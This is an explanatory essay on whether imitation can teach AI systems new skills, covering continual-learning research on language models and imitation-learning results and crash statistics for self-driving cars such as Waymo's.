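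Another experiment is harder to explain away. The agent made 100 pulls, choosing among ten levers each time. The levers that gave rewards were usually odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in the test. The copy did nearly as well as the original algorithm, so the results of its pulls must have overridden a strong habit from training. Still, an agent could do fairly well on this task by pulling whichever lever had given the best results so far, and that requires far less than learning Breakout from nothing.

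Marks said he would be persuaded if an agent trained on Dark Room could learn a really different task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. Byrnes proposed another test that would take few resources: cut off the recorded histories well before the original learner reached its best play, and see whether the copy passed the highest score in its data. He compared the existing results to watching a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, then using the same trick to win in two. Someone who does this has learned how to beat that opponent, which is different from learning how to learn. A commenter mentioned later systems that had trained on more varied tasks and adapted to new ones, but conceded that a graph offered as proof didn't show a copy outdoing its teacher.

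### Putting new knowledge into the weights

If notes aren't enough, developers can keep updating the model's weights. The traditional worry is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on old ones. Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that scale has made this much less serious. Larger networks have more room, so new learning interferes less with old. Language models could hardly be trained by pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in turn if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

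Lampinen thinks the real weakness of language models is cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have practised a vast number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as quickly or reliably as that experience might suggest.

One promising method, context distillation, is itself a kind of imitation. A model answers questions with a document in front of it, and a copy of the model learns to give the same answers without the document. Training lowers the average of

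log p(answer | question and document) − log p′(answer | question),

where p is the original model and p′ is the copy. The copy ends up with the document's contents in its weights, but training it for each new document is slow.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to read a document and produce the weight change directly, in under a second. The change is a LoRA adapter, a compact correction made by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 2,000 by 2,000 table of weights, a typical adapter needs 32,000 numbers instead of 4 million. In one test, the network had to absorb a long text containing a hidden four-digit number. It had trained on passages of at most 256 tokens, but the adapted model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times what the underlying model could normally read. On a standard set of reading questions,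 the adapted model scored 82.5% as high as it did with the passage in view.

Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, and the tests were indeed about storing facts. The method is also limited because the copy imitates a model that has the document in its context window. If that model can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook, the copy can't learn to understand the textbook by imitating it.

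Repeating the process might get round this. A model could absorb the first chapter into its weights, read the second with those new weights, and continue through the book, starting each chapter changed by the last, as a student does. One of Byrnes's critics expects occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning, or something only slightly cleverer, to be enough. Byrnes agrees that such a loop would be continual learning in his sense, but he doesn't think language models could use it to invent useful new concepts.

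Developers already run a slow version of the loop, in a loose sense, when they use records of one model's successes and failures to train the next. The software company Cursor has used reinforcement learning on users' sessions to update its coding model as often as every five hours. Lampinen thinks that a combination of notes, retrieval and distillation might be enough, and that cost has held it back more than any proven inadequacy. He also thinks the underlying mistake may be the sharp division between a model's context and its weights, since memory in the brain works across every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

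### Whether agents improve with experience

Several groups published tests of these abilities in 2026. The models had generally also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the tests don't measure the effects of imitation alone.

*CL-bench* (2026) comes closest to Byrnes's textbook. Experts wrote 500 sets of material containing knowledge that couldn't have been in the models' training data, along with 1,899 tasks that require it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. A few months later, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve existing methods for helping models and found that they gained little over putting all the material in the prompt. It also traced 95.5% of about 17,500 specification items to the task or its material, usually to an explicit statement. Some failures may therefore come from overlooking details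 in a long text rather than from being unable to grasp a new idea.

Other tests measure whether an agent gets better from one task to the next. This is hard to isolate because a stronger model may score higher without learning anything along the way. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) addresses this by building hidden patterns into six kinds of work, such as forecasting epidemics and querying databases. A model can't know the patterns in advance, so it improves only by using earlier attempts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) arranges realistic work in levels that an agent has to pass in order. The agent's weights are frozen, but it keeps its notes. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) also gives an agent a series of tasks, in this case machine-learning research problems, and measures how experience from earlier problems affects its starting point, exploration and final result.

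Notes help, though the gains so far are modest. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 12 rounds of repair problems and let it store instructions that had passed a test. Across 27 runs, its average performance was 0.055 higher than that of an agent that never updated its memory, with scores around 0.7 to 0.8. The gain appeared only when the agent kept separate notes for each type of problem. With one shared memory, it did slightly worse than with none, because advice that helped with one type of problem hurt its performance on another.

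*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long periods of use. They repeat mistakes and have trouble when old information conflicts with new. Better-organised notes may fix much of this. An agent that keeps repeating an error may have failed to retrieve the right note, so these results don't prove that its weights have to change for it to improve.

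### Withholding a whole field

Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would be more decisive, and researchers have already run a roughly similar one. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The researchers gave a series of such models a few example programs in Python, a language created decades later, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem.

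They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly as the models grew.

This fits Byrnes's prediction but is weak evidence for it. A few examples help much less than a textbook, and the models had no long period of study in which to write and revise notes. They were also small by current standards and were trained on badly scanned books. Levine and colleagues found that training on raw scans was only 30% as efficient as training on clean human transcriptions. Some later knowledge, such as the existence of the United Nations, had also leaked in. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a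 much harder test of the same type, in which a model trained on what people knew in 1911 would have to discover general relativity.

A proper version of the experiment would compare three ways of learning the missing field. One copy of the model would have only the textbooks. Another would also have months' worth of computing time to write notes and try exercises, with its weights fixed. A third would retrain on its own work as it went. All three would then attempt problems that the books don't answer, and a model trained normally would attempt them too, to show that they are solvable. To measure imitation alone, the researchers would have to use base models and leave out rewards.

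If the second copy did well, Byrnes would be wrong about the case he chose. If only the third did, he would be right that notes can't replace changing weights, but his doubts about models that retrain themselves would look much weaker. A failure by all three would be harder to interpret. Removing linear algebra also removes much of modern physics and statistics, so the model might simply be worse at mathematics. Withholding an unrelated field of similar size from another model would help check this.

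A cheaper experiment could test the point about depth directly. Researchers could invent a subject in which each definition depends on the one before, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues invented an arithmetic, and gradually lengthen the chain. If Byrnes is right, a frozen model should start to fail when the chain needs more steps than its layers can perform in one pass, even if it can write unlimited notes. If his critics are right, a model that has learned to write good notes should be able to continue past that point.

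## What self-driving cars have shown

Engineers have tested imitation in driving for longer than any of these proposed experiments would run. They were training networks to steer by example in the late 1980s. Recordings of ordinary driving are plentiful, but most journeys are uneventful, and rare situations can be fatal. In 2026, driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities and crash much less often per mile than human drivers, though regulators are still investigating why some drive past stopped school buses.

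### Teaching a van to recover

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a small network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network used a coarse camera picture and laser range readings to choose among 45 steering directions. It learned from 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads, each labelled with the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace.

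Drawing realistic pictures of busier roads would have been too difficult, so the next version learned by copying a human driver. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on live camera pictures and the driver's steering. After about five minutes of training, the network could drive the same road, including stretches it had never seen, at up to 20 miles per hour.

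A good driver's steering includes hardly any examples of recovery. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted and rotated each picture to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres out of place or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. It then calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the driver's line. This was a practical answer to compounding error about two decades before Ross and Bagnell proved their bound. It worked because simple geometry gives the right response to drifting, which it doesn't do for situations such as a police officer waving traffic onto the pavement.

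### Sixty days of driving

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, tried imitation on a much larger scale. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous driving, roughly equal to driving an hour a day for four years. A separate system found the cars, people and traffic lights and drew them on a map seen from above, so the network didn't have to interpret camera images. The network chose a path for the next two seconds, and a controller turned that path into steering and braking.

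In simulation, plain behaviour cloning could follow lanes and stop for signs and red lights, but it did badly in harder situations. When it started out of position on a curve, it did not recover in any of 20 trials. When a parked car blocked part of the road, it hit the car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it.

The researchers then moved the car in some recorded examples by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to where the driver had gone. Some of these invented paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, so the researchers also added penalties:

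loss = w × (difference from the driver's path) + penalties for hitting things, leaving the road and similar errors.

For each example, w was 0 or 1 with equal probability, so about half the time training used only the penalties and not the driver's behaviour. The resulting network recovered from all 20 bad starts and hit the parked car in only 10% of trials. It also drove a real car, though it was not yet as good as conventional planning software.

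Waymo's researchers used no reinforcement learning, but the penalties supplied the same kind of information as a reward. The researchers had to add this information because careful drivers hardly ever crash, so recordings of them contain almost no evidence about which paths end in a crash.

On 10,000 recorded examples, the plain cloner predicted the human paths more accurately than the improved network, even though the improved network drove far better. Choosing between them by prediction error alone would have selected the worse driver. As with the Go network that predicted professionals' moves well but played worse, resemblance to human behaviour was a poor measure of skill.

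### Braking because the brake light is on

A cloned policy can also match the recordings for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a camera that can see both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that brakes only when the light is on will have a very low loss on the recordings. But when the policy is driving, the light is off and stays off because the policy doesn't brake, even if a pedestrian steps into the road. If the dashboard had been covered in the recordings, the same network would have had to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

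The brake light was an illustration, but the researchers produced the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by showing the learner its previous action. In Pong, a learner shown this predicted unseen demonstrations better but scored fewer points. They also cite another team's experiment in a realistic driving game. A policy that knew the car's recent path predicted better than one that didn't, but it covered only 54% of the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

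One of Pomerleau's networks learned to drive on a real, poorly defined dirt track with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on the left. The ChauffeurNet researchers feared that their network would make a similar mistake and stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, as it always was in the recordings. They hid the car's past movements in half of the training examples so that the network had to use the sign.

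De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general method. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then searched for the subset that gave good driving. With ten possible cues, there are 1,024 subsets. They chose among them either by asking the demonstrator what to do in selected situations or by letting the network drive and scoring it with a reward. Recordings alone are not enough to make this choice, because the brake light and the braking always occur together in them.

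The demonstrator's gaze can also provide some of the missing information. *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze records to direct the network towards the relevant parts of the picture. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that wrong cues remain a hazard. Apart from questioning the demonstrator, which is laborious, each case has needed its own remedy, and no one has shown that a remedy for one case works on another. The same paper notes that some researchers blame these failures on distribution shift instead. The two explanations overlap, because a wrong cue causes failures only when it stops coinciding with the right action.

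### Stopped cars that stay stopped

More data can strengthen a policy's reliance on a wrong cue. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, the driver's next action is to stay still in 299 of the 300 pictures. A policy that learns "if the car isn't moving, don't move" will be right for 99.7% of those pictures, but it will never drive off when the light turns green.

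*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) tested driving policies in a simulator. The policies learned only by imitating a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, and they were trained on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of its driving. In most tests, including those with heavy traffic or a new town, 10 hours gave the best results. As the amount of data increased, so did the share of journeys that failed because the car sat still.

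The extra hours came from the same small town and consisted mostly of the same few behaviours, so they added little variety. Lin and colleagues later found, similarly, that giving robots more demonstrations in the same room hardly helped. Codevilla's result is therefore evidence about repetitive data, and a larger, more varied collection might have continued to help.

Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the picture, which made it respond more to traffic lights and free space. Some cars still got stuck. The improved policy completed 97% of journeys in an empty version of the town it had trained in but 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, the figures were 90% and 24%. Other road users thus caused much more difficulty than unfamiliar streets.

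### Adding a reward for the hardest scenes

Waymo's researchers later tested directly whether reward helps in rare situations. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) split more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second scenes. A separate network, trained on scenes that people had labelled, estimated how likely each ten-second scene was to produce a collision or near miss when a Waymo planning program drove through it in simulation. The researchers used these estimates to select the hardest 10% and the hardest 1% of scenes.

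Their combined method increases

expected reward + λ × average log probability of the driver's recorded actions,

where λ sets the weight given to imitation. The reward only penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the edge of the road. Everything else about driving, such as keeping up with traffic, has to come from the recordings. In a familiar scene, both parts of the formula guide the policy. In a scene unlike any recording, the reward does most of the work.

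The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure is any collision or departure from the road. In the second row, the policy drives in the simulator and learns to drive in ways that another network, trained to distinguish its driving from a person's, classifies as human.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered compared with the human driver |
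|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, where Waymo's researchers had expected imitation to be weakest, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitator and 55% less often than behaviour cloning. Over all scenes, it did slightly worse than the better imitator and covered less ground. Reinforcement learning alone did badly overall, which supports the middle view that practice works best when added to imitation.

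The choice of training scenes mattered nearly as much as the reward. A policy cloned from 6.4 million ordinary scenes failed on 9.74% of the hardest ones. Cloning only 400,000 scenes from the hardest tenth reduced the failure rate to 5.79%, but using just 40,000 scenes from the hardest 1% raised it again to 7.66%. An imitator can get much better at rare cases if developers give those cases more weight, but it still needs plenty of examples.

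The simulator was crude because other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so they could run into it if it slowed down more than the human driver had. Such collisions accounted for 15 of 40 sampled failures with the combined method and 6 of 40 with the better imitator, so the test probably understates the benefit of reward. A failure rate of 2.81% per ten-second scene is about ten failures an hour, too many for any taxi to operate, so the experiment is useful only for comparing ways of training.

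### Crash rates in 2026

Waymo's taxis drive far better than those research policies, but they also have detailed maps, laser sensors and staff who can send a car guidance remotely. Their crash record reflects that whole system, and nobody outside the company can say how much of their performance comes from imitation.

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study covered about 50 million driverless miles, and Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles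 compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

These rates imply about 64 Waymo crashes, compared with 203 for human drivers over the same distance. A count of 64 could easily vary by about 16 in either direction by chance, far too little to explain the gap.

Comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers is difficult because companies must report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while people often don't report theirs to anyone. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical of the comparison because data on automated cars are much harder to sort through. But if Teoh and colleagues had missed half of the reportable crashes, Waymo's true rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below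 the human rate. Human drivers also leave some reportable crashes unreported, so their recorded rate is lower than their true rate.

Waymo's advantage varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. San Francisco's streets may be harder for the cars, or human drivers there may crash less often than those in the other two cities. We can't determine which from these averages. The study also doesn't provide evidence about Tesla or any other company with different sensors and software.

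Waymo's own figures are more favourable and cover more driving. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. An 82% reduction implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,026. Waymo chose the comparison, but its claim agrees in direction with the insurers' study.

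In a mailing-list discussion with Chambers, Koopman warned against comparing cars that drive in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. Teoh and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing cars and human drivers in the same areas and years. Koopman also objected that an overall crash rate can hide concentrations of risk, such as careless driving in one kind of situation or a shift of danger from passengers to pedestrians.

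### Why deaths are so hard to measure

Crashes are common enough to count, but deaths are much rarer. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

The calculation is the 3/n bound for clean tests, worked backwards. With F as the chance of a death in any one mile, solving (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

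n = log 0.05 / log(1 − F) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. If their death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

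Waymo has since come close to the smaller figure by carrying paying passengers. The report that Slashdot links to puts its total at 271 million miles. At the 2013 human fatality rate, driving that distance would lead to about three deaths on average, with a 5% chance of none. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same, but Waymo has changed its software and moved into new cities. The human rate is a national average that includes motorcycles and country roads.

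The insurers' 50 million miles are therefore plenty for comparing ordinary crashes but far too few for comparing deaths, since human drivers would have caused only about half a death on average over that distance. Fewer ordinary crashes probably mean fewer deaths too, but deaths depend much more on rare events.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating Waymo after a video showed one of its cars driving round a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo said it had finished correcting the software on 17 November 2025, and filed a recall the next month.

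NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Its filing describes "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after the software fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was inadequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The company's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

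Waymo's incident rate may have fallen even if most of the incidents came after the correction. If there were 40 incidents in 10 million miles before it and 60 in 40 million miles afterwards, for example, the rate would have fallen by more than 60%. To know whether it fell, we would need the number of incidents and how often Waymo's cars met stopped buses in each period. But the problem did continue after engineers had identified it and tried to remove it.

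Stopped school buses are a common sight. Any licensed driver knows the rule, and someone who had never heard of it might still slow down on seeing children and flashing lights. The hard part for a car may be a detail of the scene, such as a stop arm that is only partly out or a bus on the far side of a wide road, but the public record doesn't show whether this is so. The incidents may not appear in a crash rate, because a car could pass a hundred stopped buses without hitting anyone and still be taking a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

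During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for human help. A stopped car can delay an ambulance but seldom hits anything, so a crash rate would also leave out most of the trouble the cars caused.

### What carries over to other work

Driving shows that a machine can outperform people on average at a difficult skill without being generally competent. A Waymo car can't load luggage or comfort a frightened passenger, and nobody expects its skill at merging to help it learn to do either. Brooks's warning against assuming wider competence applies here. The driving policies in these experiments learned mostly from driving, whereas people already know about things like water and children before they learn to drive.

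The failures of ALVINN, ChauffeurNet and Codevilla's policies are weaker evidence against broad imitation than against imitation of one skill. Language models are trained on a large part of human writing, which includes descriptions of school buses, power cuts and police officers directing traffic. A car that could use such knowledge might handle a scene that no driving record contains.

Driving is easier than most open-ended work in some ways. Engineers can define the worst outcomes precisely enough to penalise them, as Lu and colleagues did with a distance of one metre, and a confused car can often stop safely. There is no comparable formula for a misleading legal opinion or a badly chosen experiment. Driving is harder in other ways, because a driver may have less than a second to respond and no chance to take it back, while a lawyer can reread a draft the next morning. A system could therefore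 be unfit to drive but still useful in an office, provided someone has time to catch its mistakes.

Researchers could run a more informative driving test by removing a whole type of situation, such as every scene with a school bus, from the driving data. They could train one policy only on the remaining scenes, and another on the same scenes after broad training on text and images. If only the second policy stopped for school buses in simulation, broad imitation would have supplied something that the driving examples lacked. Crash totals from real roads can't show this, because a company has a strong incentive to add the missing scenes as soon as it finds them.
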